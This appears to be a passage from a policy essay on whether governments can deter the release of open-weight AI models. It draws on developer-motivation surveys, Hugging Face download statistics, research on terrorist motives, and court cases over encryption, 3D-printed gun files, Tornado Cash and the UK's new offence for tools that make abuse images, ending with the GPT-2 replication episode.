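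Lakhani and Wolf (2003), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, surveyed 684 developers in 287 open-source projects over the web. They found that the strongest driver of effort was enjoyment, in particular how creative someone felt while working on the project. Academic theorists had argued that the main driver was outside rewards such as better jobs. Self-reports may exaggerate how much more enjoyment mattered, because "I enjoy it" is a more flattering answer than "I want a better job".

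A state trying to deter open-source developers needs to know about their jobs as well as their motives, because someone who writes code for fun can still lose a job over it. For the 2020 FOSS Contributor Survey, the Linux Foundation and a Harvard laboratory analyzed answers from 1,196 contributors to free and open source software (FOSS). Their main reasons for contributing were to add a feature or fix they needed, to enjoy learning, and to do creative or enjoyable work, according to BetaNews' *Open source developers spend less than three percent of their time*. About 75% had full-time jobs, and 52% had an employer or client who paid them specifically to write open-source software. In the Linux Foundation's *Open Source Jobs Remain Secure During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), 56% said that their open-source work had been important in getting their current job.

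Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, repeated questions from three surveys of the early 2000s, including Lakhani and Wolf's, to see what had changed. They recruited 242 contributors in June and July 2020, mostly through social media and personal contacts. Of those who answered the question about money, 61% were unpaid. Participants first explained in their own words why they had started contributing and why they continued, then rated 21 reasons on a five-point agreement scale. The table compares the ratings with Lakhani and Wolf's results and with the answers people gave before they saw the list.

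| Motive | Rank among ten reasons, Lakhani and Wolf | Rank among 21 reasons, Gerosa and colleagues | Share who named it unprompted as a reason to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (writing code is stimulating) | 1 | 2 | 19% |
| Learning | 2 | 1 | 23% |
| Ideology (source code should be open) | 4 | 6 | 9% |
| Career | 8 | 11 | 7% |
| Reputation | 10 | 10 | 11% |
| Pay | Not compared | 20 | 17% |

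The answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. When Gerosa and colleagues offered career opportunities as a reason, 67% agreed, but only 7% had mentioned a career unprompted as a reason to continue. Pay ranks near the bottom of the listed reasons, yet more people mentioned it unprompted than mentioned career or reputation. It probably matters a great deal to the minority who receive it and hardly at all to everyone else. A state that threatened open-source income would therefore strongly influence some contributors but have no effect on most.

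Reputation has become more important to open-source developers. It ranked last of ten reasons for contributing in Lakhani and Wolf's survey, and fifth when Gerosa and colleagues ranked the same ten using their own survey. It also matters more to people as they stay involved, with 4% naming it as a reason they started and 11% as a reason they continued. Developers earn this reputation by releasing things, and a state cannot easily threaten to take it away.

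The ideology figures are more encouraging for deterrence. About 80% agreed that source code should be open, but disliking proprietary software and wanting to defeat it ranked eighteenth of the 21 reasons. Because most of these programmers believe in openness without wanting to defeat proprietary software, a bargain could protect ordinary releases and restrict a few.

### What people who publish models say

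Evidence about AI developers is more limited. For *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects, run by groups ranging from Meta to volunteers. They chose established projects, so the sample leaves out hobbyists. The developers said they were motivated by enjoyment, recognition and careers, much as other programmers are. One, from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, guessed that half of China's open-source AI community were doctoral students who did nothing but work and sleep.

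Some of the other reasons are specific to AI. Teams in Thailand, Poland and Southeast Asia wanted models that handled their own languages well. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute had used 800,000 hours of publicly funded processor time on one model and felt they owed the public something in return. A developer at the National Library of Norway said the library releases whatever it is allowed to because the government pays for it. The government could stop such a release simply by changing the library's instructions.

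Several projects began because someone else had kept a model or its ingredients private. The volunteer group EleutherAI, the thousand-person BigScience workshop and the German-led OpenGPT-X project all set out to recreate OpenAI's GPT-2 or GPT-3 in the open. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model without the data or training code, the Ant Group developer's laboratory tried to reproduce the results and publish the missing parts. If a state frightens one laboratory into holding something back, the next laboratory to publish it may get more credit. Trager and Zagorcheva worried that terrorist groups could replace individuals who had been scared off, but among open developers, one laboratory's withdrawal may give others more reason to take its place.

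*Open AI in the Wild* (2026) studied hobbyists by sorting what people wrote on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for running open models on one's own machine. It lists 19 cases of people sharing a project to get feedback, 14 to teach others what they had learned, three to inspire others, and one for entertainment. The numbers are small, and people showing a project to a friendly audience are unlikely to say they did it to annoy a regulator. The counts still suggest that useful replies from strangers are part of the reward for publishing.

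Most people who publish on Hugging Face are hard for researchers to survey. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) identified 90,351 contributors of language models and found public email addresses for 5,981 of them, about one in fifteen, on their linked GitHub profiles. They invited 697 of these people and got 50 replies. The questions were mainly about practical matters such as documentation, so the replies reveal little about motives.

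This method tends to miss anonymous uploaders, since people who hide behind a screen name are unlikely to link it to a profile with a contact address. A deterring state therefore knows least about the developers it would find hardest to punish. Surveys of contributors are also unlikely to reach the few executives who decide whether a company publishes its strongest model.

Even a perfect survey of developers' motives for publishing would not measure how large a penalty would outweigh those motives. A developer may truthfully rank enjoyment above career and still give up an enjoyable project after the first letter from a prosecutor.

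### Who publishes on Hugging Face

Platform data record behavior rather than opinions, and they include anonymous developers. Two of the interviewers, Cailean Osborne and Jennifer Ding, had reported with Hannah Rose Kirk in 2024 that 1% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99% of downloads. The site has since grown much larger, but downloads are still highly concentrated. A report summarized by baeke.info (2026) in November counted 2.96 million public model repositories, of which 1.5%, or about 44,000, accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

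*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one download per user per day to keep automatic requests from inflating the totals. The 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks came to 2,875 different models, which accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face (2026) attributes the same 49.6% to 200 models, which looks like a misreading of this result. Downloads are concentrated either way, but a government would have many more models to watch if the number is 2,875.

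Most uploads attract hardly any attention. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) started from the 2.67 million repositories on the site in February 2026. After they excluded recent uploads and those too small to be likely to contain a model, 967,002 remained, and fewer than 7% of these had two or more "likes". Employers may notice a model that nobody has liked, and many uploads are probably backups or research by-products that were never meant to impress anyone. Still, the typical uploader seems to gain little standing from publishing, so the threat of punishment probably has only a small benefit to outweigh. That small benefit helps deterrence only if the uploader thinks punishment is at all likely.

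Companies used to dominate. Longpre and colleagues divided downloads by the kind of account that had published the model:

| Publisher | Share of downloads, 2022 and earlier | Share of downloads, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 69.2% | 37.0% |
| Individual user | 16.5% | 38.7% |
| University | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| Nonprofit | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Online community | 0.0% | 9.6% |

These figures make individuals look more independent than they are. Many individuals and online communities depend on companies to publish models, which they then repackage to run on ordinary computers. Three such groups, listed on Hugging Face as lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

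The share of downloads attributed to individuals also depends on how one counts. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reproduces a 2025 table that puts it at 13.9%, while Longpre and colleagues put it at 33.8% for models created in the year to August 2025. The periods differ somewhat, but the gap is probably mostly because the table uses public totals, which include automated systems repeatedly downloading popular models. A state that influenced the companies would reach most downloads if the lower figure is right, but would miss a third if the higher one is, and it may struggle to identify the individuals behind them.

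Large firms' accounts are easy to identify, and Hugging Face says that more than 30% of the Fortune 500 have verified accounts there. But the companies that matter most for deterrence are increasingly outside the United States. Before late 2022, American publishers accounted for more than 60% of downloads, and Google, Meta and OpenAI alone had 40% to 60%. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attribute 17.1% of downloads to China and 15.8% to the United States.

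*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found a wider gap by tracking only about 1,500 leading language models. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million, close to half of all downloads in the sample. In February 2026, people downloaded Qwen models more than twice as often as those of the next eight organizations combined. Most of Qwen's lead comes from small models, so Alibaba's share of downloads overstates its share of dangerous capability. Even so, Alibaba would change what people download more by ceasing to publish models than deterring thousands of volunteers would.

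### Why companies publish weights

Companies say openly that releasing weights is good for business. Linåker and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying he wanted everyone to use the company's Llama models because more users would make "the flywheel" spin faster and improve Llama itself. A Meta employee told them that the company promotes Llama on other firms' products, from phones to medical devices. They also cite a leaked memo in which Google developers warned that Google had "no moat" against open-source rivals and urged it to let open source work for it. The memo is better evidence than the interviews because its writers were trying to persuade colleagues and did not expect the public to read it.

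Smaller companies want to be noticed. A developer at SCB 10X, the venture arm of a Thai bank, said that if a firm keeps its model private "no one will know how good your model is". The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit, finds that openness helps it recruit people who would otherwise go to industry. These are Lerner and Tirole's career concerns applied to organizations, since a release shows investors, customers and job applicants what the team can do.

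In China, according to Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek Moment"*, leading companies came to treat open release as part of their long-term competitive strategy after DeepSeek's success with R1 in January 2025. Baidu, which had favored closed models, went from no releases on the site in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025. (Hugging Face earns its living from open models and has an interest in describing the trend as permanent.)

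Some companies have changed how openly they release models. Lambert and Brand note that Meta released few models in the year before their report, though programmers kept building on Llama. OpenAI kept its leading models closed for years, then published the weights of two models in August 2025. Since companies open and close their models as the market changes, a state could probably influence them by making openness more or less profitable, for example by refusing government contracts to firms that publish models above a stated level of risk. Companies could weigh such a rule like any other business decision. This approach would be much harder to use on the Norwegian library or the Thai language team, which do not publish to make money.

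### Friendship and politics in terrorist groups

The political scientist Max Abrahms argues in *What Terrorists Really Want* (2008) that terrorists are rational but use terrorism mainly to form close bonds with other terrorists. This challenges the model behind much of counterterrorism, in which groups use violence as a rational way to win political concessions. If he is right, most terrorists don't care above everything about a political cause, even though that seems to be what sets them apart from the people described above.

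Abrahms starts from terrorist behavior that makes little political sense. In *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists*, the security writer Bruce Schneier summarizes Abrahms's observation that groups often attack anonymously, so the target country cannot offer them concessions. They also attack rivals with the same platform, radically change their own platforms, and refuse to disband even after achieving their stated goals. All of this is easier to understand if members mainly want to belong to something, like young people who join street gangs.

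Research on recruitment supports the same conclusion. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist who collected the biographies of 172 jihadists for a book published in 2004, found that most had joined through friends or relatives. In many cases, friendship came before commitment to the cause. Sageman relied largely on public records, which cover well-known members better than obscure ones, so his data have a gap similar to the one in surveys of developers.

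Erica Chenoweth and colleagues (2009), in *What Makes Terrorists Tick*, replied that Abrahms had gone too far. They argue that a strategic account can explain the same puzzles if it considers what happens inside a group. For instance, a leader who attacks a rival with the same platform may be competing for recruits and money. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because people can join for their friends while their leaders plan for political ends. Sageman's evidence bears much more on why people join than on what leaders want.

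This narrows the contrast with open developers. On average, about 80% of Gerosa and colleagues' respondents agreed with each of the survey's statements about kinship, such as liking the team and wanting to take part in the open-source scene, while only 9% named ideology unprompted as a reason to continue. Many programmers, like many militants, would probably miss the company more than the cause if they left, though leaving is far safer for programmers because they don't risk being shot for it.

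The finding also complicates Trager and Zagorcheva's advice to threaten a highly motivated group's political goals. Such a threat may work on leaders, as it seems to have done with the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, but have little effect on members who stay for one another. A state has no comparable need to break up friendships among developers. Linåker and colleagues describe research showing that people on Hugging Face gather around a new model and soon move on to the next one, and Hugging Face puts the average period of interest at about six weeks. These people are attached more to the wider community than to any single project. A developer who withholds one dangerous model can post in the same forum the next day, whereas a militant who refuses to take part in an attack may lose his place in the group. A developer can therefore obey a narrow threat with little social loss. A campaign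 against open release in general would threaten the community itself and give its members the same reason to close ranks that militants have.

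## Prosecutions and sanctions against people who published code

Court files add to the survey evidence by showing what some programmers did when a government threatened to take away something they valued. Since the early 1990s, governments have used export law, criminal law and financial sanctions against people who put encryption software, gun designs and a cryptocurrency tool online under their own names. None of these cases involved open-weight AI, but the publishers resemble its developers more than terrorists do. Officials could find them easily, many people approved of what they had done, and nobody could get the files back.

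### Encryption and the arms-export rules

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that let ordinary people encrypt email strongly enough to keep governments from reading it. An acquaintance posted it on American bulletin boards, and people abroad soon had copies. American law then treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was punishable by up to ten years in prison. The Customs Service opened an investigation in 1993, and a grand jury in San Jose, California, heard evidence. Officials now use export law to threaten AI companies too.

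Zimmermann was easy to find, but showing that he had exported anything was harder because he had not sent the program abroad himself. He hired lawyers, gave interviews, testified to Congress and kept improving PGP. From 1994, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) distributed it to people who confirmed that they were in the United States or Canada. In 1995, MIT Press published the source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book because the export rules did not restrict printed matter in the same way. In 1997, volunteers in Europe scanned a printed copy of a newer version into their computers.

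The government closed the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann or explaining why, and he started a company to sell PGP. The three-year investigation had punished him, in a sense, with worry and legal fees, but it had also made him famous and publicized his program. Trager and Zagorcheva's theory implies that a state cannot threaten the standing someone earns from the act it wants to prevent, and in this case the state increased that standing.

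Daniel Bernstein, by contrast, asked the State Department in 1992 whether the same rules allowed him to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had devised as a graduate student at Berkeley. Officials told him that he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The majority held that cryptographers' source code was expression and that officials could not demand a licence before publication under rules that gave them almost unlimited discretion.

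People often cite *Bernstein* as establishing that code is speech, but it is not binding law. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. In January 2000, the government relaxed its rules on publicly available source code, and the court dropped the rehearing as moot. Bernstein later designed ChaCha20, a descendant of Snuffle that now protects a large share of web traffic.

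For several years, the threat of prosecution influenced Bernstein with almost no effort from the government, because he took the rules seriously enough to ask whether they covered his code. It did little to limit the supply of encryption, since anyone abroad could already use PGP. A licensing rule for AI models might have the same weakness, because Ai2 would probably apply for a licence but someone uploading models under a screen name would not.

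### Defense Distributed's gun files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by the law student Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a 3D-printable, single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department wrote that the posting might break arms-export rules and told Wilson to take the files down while officials decided. He did, but by then people had downloaded them about 100,000 times, and copies were on file-sharing sites. The letter was a case of compellence that changed Wilson's behavior but did not remove the design from the internet.

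Wilson sued in 2015. The courts refused to suspend the rules during the case, but in 2018 the federal government settled and agreed to let him publish. A group of states then persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to block the settlement from taking effect. New Jersey also began its own campaign against Wilson's company, as *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes.

The Third Circuit federal appeals court's ruling in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) records in unusual detail how the publisher Defense Distributed reacted to each threat. In July 2018 the state's attorney general threatened to sue unless the company stopped publishing gun files for New Jersey residents by August 1. The company took the files off its website by July 31, then sold them by post on USB drives and memory cards. In November the legislature made it a crime to distribute such files to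 anyone in the state without a gun manufacturer's licence. The company put the files back online in 2020, but it now refuses access to people outside the United States and people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence.

The threats clearly deterred the company, though on a small scale. It obeyed each threat as narrowly as it could and kept doing whatever the threat did not cover. An AI company might respond the same way to one country's law, by blocking downloads there and leaving its weights available everywhere else. The block would do little to keep the weights out, because a single person outside the country could pass them on.

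Both sides also spent years arguing about which court should hear the case. Defense Distributed sued in Texas, where a judge sent its claims against New Jersey to a New Jersey court. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, ruled that the judge was wrong and told him to ask for the claims back, but the New Jersey court refused. Because judges in different places can disagree this strongly about a threat, its credibility depends partly on where a developer can sue.

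In February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's suit. The judges held that the company had failed to explain what its files did or communicated, and noted that it had declined a chance to add those details. They did not decide whether gun files are speech. The court denied a rehearing on April 10 (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). The company and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, petitioned the Supreme Court on August 10. New Jersey had until September 11 to respond (Josh C, *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court*). The state's law remains in force.

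The company also argued that New Jersey's law was too vague for anyone to know which files it covered. The judges disagreed because the law applies to a narrow class of digital models and depends on a factual question, whether a file can program a printer to make a gun or part of one. A legislature would find it hard to be as exact about AI. A ban on AI models that "may be used" in a cyberattack would cover almost every model that writes good software. MIRI identified the same problem with red lines. An unclear law can confuse developers, and a judge may also strike it down.

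### Tornado Cash

Cryptocurrency transactions are public, so anyone can follow money from one account to another. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides the link between accounts. A user deposits a fixed amount into a shared pool and later withdraws the same amount to a new account, using a cryptographic proof that they made a deposit without revealing which one. The pools are smart contracts, programs stored on the Ethereum network that run whenever someone sends them a valid request. Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev launched the service in 2019. In 2020 they gave up the power to change or shut down the main pools.

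On August 8, 2022, the US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use the service. The Treasury said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it, including $455 million stolen by North Korean hackers. GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, removed the project and suspended its developers' accounts. The cryptographer Matthew Green soon posted a copy so that his students could study it. In September the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy, discuss and teach the code, and GitHub restored the project. The code remained easy to find throughout, and Tornado Cash's pools kept running.

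Dutch police arrested Pertsev in Amsterdam two days after the sanctions began. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering. His lawyers argued that he could not control what strangers did with the pools, but the judges held him responsible for helping to build a system without adequate barriers to abuse. In February 2025 a court let him prepare his appeal at home under electronic monitoring.

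American prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov in August 2023. Agents arrested Storm in Washington State but could not reach Semenov. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions. Storm asked the judge to set the conviction aside.

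The prosecutors relied on what the developers had done around the code, such as running a website for it and making money from a related digital token, and did not argue that writing software was itself a crime. That distinction would protect most open developers, who publish a model and run no service with it, but might not protect a company that also hosts its model for customers. Two weeks after the verdict, a senior Justice Department official told a cryptocurrency conference that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. The following November, judges still sentenced the two founders of another mixer, Samourai Wallet, to five and four years in prison after they pleaded guilty to conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

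Six users of Tornado Cash, funded by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, had meanwhile challenged the sanctions. In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit ruled in their favor in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The 1977 law behind the sanctions lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. The judges held that the unchangeable pools were not property, because nobody could own them or stop anyone from using them. The North Korean hackers could keep using the pools despite the sanctions. The judges acknowledged that criminals had done harm with the service but said that only Congress could update the law. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025, and the next month a Texas judge barred it from reimposing the sanctions.

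The government could therefore imprison the developers, but they could no longer change the pools. It could also deter law-abiding users and the businesses that served them, but it had no way to threaten the pools themselves. Decentralized training networks may create the same difficulty. Published weights fit existing law more easily, since a company may hold copyright or trade secrets in them, but threatening their developer also has no effect on copies that strangers have already downloaded.

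### Whether model weights are speech

The First Amendment limits the US government's power to punish speech, so the threats an American court would allow against open developers depend partly on whether publishing model weights counts as speech. Vagle (2026) calls the answer unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Most of the arguments on both sides come from the encryption and gun cases.

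Courts ask first whether the First Amendment applies to speech at all (coverage), and then whether the speaker wins (protection). The best argument that model weights are covered rests on how researchers use them. In *Bernstein*, the Ninth Circuit majority relied on evidence that cryptographers used source code to state ideas precisely and let colleagues test them. Ai2 published its Olmicro training snapshots for a similar reason. The Sixth Circuit went further in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a suit by a law professor who wanted to post encryption code online. It held that the First Amendment protects source code in general, much as it protects a musical score that most people cannot read.

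Programmers write source code in a language that other programmers can read. Training sets a model's weights, and nobody chooses the billions of individual numbers or can explain what most of them do. Weights therefore look more like object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. The Ninth Circuit expressed no opinion on object code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a film-industry suit against a magazine publisher who had posted a program for unlocking DVDs, the Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment covered object code when one programmer used it to communicate with another. But it also held that a programmer's instructions to a computer are never protected speech.

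The best argument against First Amendment coverage of code comes from a 2026 Third Circuit decision, which holds that the amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. The judges rejected the comparison with music because a written score cannot carry out a task by itself. They found such code closer to aeronautical charts, which other courts have treated as technical products. They also used the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that kicking people in the shins effectively conveys what a kick in the shins is, but is not constitutionally protected.

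Under the Third Circuit's test, a judge looks at what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what it conveys. Two developers who publish similar weights could therefore get different rulings. Ai2 could point to scientists who study its snapshots. Moonshot could point to its technical reports, though most of its customers want a working product. An uploader who strips out a model's refusals could call the release a protest against censorship, and a judge would have to decide whether anyone understood it that way. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the decision improves technology companies' chances of protection if they can persuade a judge that their code is expressive.

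The Supreme Court could replace this test. Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the justices whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something, or only code that shows further signs of being expressive. The broader reading would help open developers considerably, because a specialist can learn something from almost any set of weights.

A developer could lose even if the First Amendment covers model weights. The judges in *Junger* and *Corley* both chose intermediate scrutiny, under which the government may restrict speech if it is pursuing an important aim other than suppressing ideas and burdens no more speech than it reasonably needs to. The Sixth Circuit sent *Junger* back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules met that standard. The Second Circuit applied the standard in *Corley* and ruled against the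 magazine publisher because the law targeted what the program did to DVDs. A government trying to prevent the release of a model that helps design pathogens could make the same argument, probably with a stronger interest than the film studios had.

American judges are especially suspicious of prior restraint, meaning a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. Vagle argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not weights count as speech. A licensing requirement can stop a file before anyone copies it, but judges would examine it most strictly. Penalties after publication are easier to defend in court but come too late to contain the file, so they help only if developers fear them beforehand.

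The constitutional argument is also weaker for the leading Chinese companies than for American ones. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans who want to download a Chinese model might still rely on their own right to receive information, which the Court recognized in 1965 in a case about communist propaganda mailed from abroad.

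### Tools for making child sexual abuse images

Zimmermann, Wilson and Storm all had supporters who paid for lawyers and argued for them in public. Someone who fine-tunes an image model to produce child sexual abuse images can expect no such help, so a government can make threats against that person that it could not sustain against an ordinary open developer.

The United Kingdom has gone furthest. Its *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on April 29, 2026, criminalises making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating such images, and possessing, supplying or offering to supply one. The word "thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so it covers model weights. The maximum sentence is five years. In England and Wales, anyone sentenced to at least twelve months in prison must also register as a sex offender, which damages a person's standing almost everywhere.

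The offence may not be in force yet. Parliament left ministers to choose a starting date, and on August 25, 2026, the official text still marked it as prospective throughout the United Kingdom. DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's briefing for the police, lists related provisions on "purported intimate image generators" as taking effect on June 29. These cover "nudification" tools, which produce fake intimate pictures. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave the police guidance on the provisions in October.

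New Jersey's legislature chose a test based on what a file can do, while Parliament chose one based on what somebody made or adapted the tool for. The British test avoids some of the trouble with drawing red lines around AI, because a general image model can produce illegal pictures without anyone having built it for that. A person who fine-tunes the same model on abuse images has plainly adapted it. A harder case is a model that its maker tuned for legal pornography while ignoring reports that users were producing images of children. The phrase "facilitating the creation" of such images may cover some cases like this, and courts will have to decide how many.

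The offence also covers people who only have a copy. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to want a model tuned to produce child abuse images, so punishing people for downloading one is not absurd, as it would be for an ordinary open-weight model. The Act gives defences to the police, the intelligence services and the communications regulator, Ofcom, and to people who can prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what they had. The government still cannot recall the file, but the threat of prosecution gives everyone in Britain who has a copy a reason to delete it.

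A hosting site commits no offence by storing such a tool for a user if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. Once the police or a charity has warned the site, it therefore risks prosecution if it leaves the file up. If a company commits the offence, directors who consented to it are personally liable. British nationals and companies can also be liable for what they do abroad. A foreigner uploading anonymously from another country remains as hard to punish as before.

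Strong threats against users have not yet stopped the practice. British law already made it a crime to create or possess abuse images, including many computer-generated ones. Yet the IWF (Internet Watch Foundation), a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed, found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. The new offence was not in force during those months, so the increase is not evidence against it. The figure also includes images from around the world and depends on how hard the charity looks. Still, the increase suggests that near-universal condemnation is not enough to deter people who expect to stay anonymous.

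American lawmakers would find it harder to copy the British offence. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on images that only appeared to show children, partly because no real child was involved in making them. Obscenity law still covers some entirely artificial images. A model trained on photographs of real abuse would be much harder to defend, and no leading AI company would want to defend one.

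### What the famous cases leave out

The table compares the publishers' responses with what happened to their code.

| Publisher | Threat | What the publisher did | Legal outcome | The code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phil Zimmermann (PGP) | Prosecution for arms export | Kept developing it in public | No charges | Always available |
| Daniel Bernstein (Snuffle) | Licence requirement backed by criminal penalties | Asked permission, then sued | Won, but the court withdrew the opinion; officials relaxed the rules | Free to publish online since 2000 |
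| Defense Distributed (gun files) | Federal letter, then New Jersey's letter and criminal law | Obeyed narrowly and sued | Federal settlement; loss in New Jersey, with a petition to the Supreme Court | Copies available throughout |
| Tornado Cash developers | Sanctions and prison | Pertsev and Storm contested the charges; Semenov stayed away | Pertsev convicted and appealing; Storm convicted on one of three charges; sanctions lifted | Pools ran throughout |

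These cases are a poor sample for estimating how often threats work. People know about them because somebody published code and a government objected. A programmer who read about Pertsev's arrest and abandoned a similar project would not appear in any court file. Famous defendants are also unusual in having the money, allies or stubbornness to fight for years.

Suppose 1,000 programmers consider publishing a forbidden tool and the threat of prison stops 950 of them. The other 50 publish, and prosecutors pursue five. Every case in the newspapers then involves someone the threat failed to stop, even though it stopped 95% of those who considered publishing.

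How much deterring that 95% helps the state depends on what the programmers were making. If all 1,000 were working on the same tool, 50 copies are enough to make it available, and the threat has failed. If each was working on a different tool, the threat has kept 950 tools out of circulation. Uploaders who remove refusals from the same popular model resemble the first group, while companies training models near the top of the open-weight rankings are closer to the second.

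Researchers have measured the chilling effect on users more successfully than the effect on people who publish code. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (2024), by four economists, three of them at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, tracks activity on Tornado Cash before and after the sanctions. Transactions and the variety of users fell substantially and stayed lower, but net deposits in most of the pools eventually returned to or exceeded their earlier level. The sanctions seem to have driven away many ordinary users without emptying the pools, which is roughly what one would expect if the people with the most to hide cared least about breaking the law.

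Evidence about how prosecutions affect authors comes mainly from people who announced that they were withholding work. In July 2001 federal agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a visiting Russian programmer, over software that removed the copy protection from electronic books. The next month Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, said that he had found serious flaws in Intel's system for protecting digital video but would not publish them, because he often traveled to the United States and feared prosecution under the same copyright law. The threat deterred him even though no one had contacted him. Before the end of the year, a group of researchers in North America published their own attack on the system.

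## Pressure from peers, hosting sites and payment firms on AI releases

Niels Ferguson kept his findings to himself because he feared prosecution, but people also hold back work when they don't expect to be charged. Colleagues can ask a developer to wait, or criticize her in public if she doesn't. A hosting site can refuse to store her files, and a payment firm can stop handling money for the site. AI releases have faced all of these pressures since 2019. Usually somebody gave in but the model, or one much like it, stayed available.

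### Two copies of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and broke with custom by publishing only a small version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cites concern about malicious uses as the reason. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) mentions fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI planned to publish larger versions in stages while watching for misuse. The largest had 1.5 billion weights, a large number at the time.

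OpenAI had described its method, so others could try to copy the model. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, did so that spring. Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) reports that he spent €600 to €800 of his own money and about 200 hours. Google supplied the expensive part, about a week on its specialized training computers, for free through a research program. Leahy promised to publish the model on July 1 "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to".

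Three OpenAI researchers spent an hour trying to dissuade Leahy from publishing the model, but he was still inclined to release it. Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, then made a different argument. He said that GPT-2 itself mattered little, but that somebody would one day build something truly dangerous, and researchers needed to be in the habit of respecting each other's safety concerns by then. On June 13, a week after announcing the release, Leahy wrote in a post called *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would keep the model private.

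He had less to give up than he had thought. According to Leahy's *Addendum* (2019), the copy performed significantly worse than the original, and it turned out to be weaker even than the small version that OpenAI had already published. He called his decision mostly symbolic. The episode is therefore poor evidence that persuasion can keep a dangerous model off the internet. It is better evidence that a young developer who believed in openness would drop a public plan for the sake of a norm, although nobody had threatened him. (Strictly, this was persuasion and not deterrence.)

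Ten weeks later two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a copy that did work. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues report that it predicted text about as well as OpenAI's model on most of the test collections. The two students had no experience with language models. They estimated that the computing would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but they got it free from the same Google program that had helped Leahy. They justified publishing by arguing that many other people could make the same copy, so withholding theirs would protect nobody, and that such models were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text.

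The Brown students had also written to the GPT-2 researchers several times with technical questions, without success. An hour of OpenAI's attention might not have changed their minds, because they had set out partly to prove that copying was easy. It had not changed Leahy's mind, even though he had asked people to argue with him.

Solaiman and colleagues mention both projects and concede that secrecy could not work as a strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results. They had found little sign of misuse. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model on November 5, 2019, about eleven weeks after the Brown copy had given the public a comparable one.

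### Who is left after persuasion

The two projects are an example of selective deterrence. Pressure works best on people who are already cautious, so it deters them and leaves the rest. Whether anyone publishes then depends on how many people are able to.

If persuasion stopped each capable person nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the chance that nobody publishes would be 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of people. That chance is 90% with one person, 59% with five, 12% with twenty and about 0.5% with fifty. Even if persuasion stopped each person 99% of the time, the chance that somebody in a group of fifty publishes would still be about 40%.

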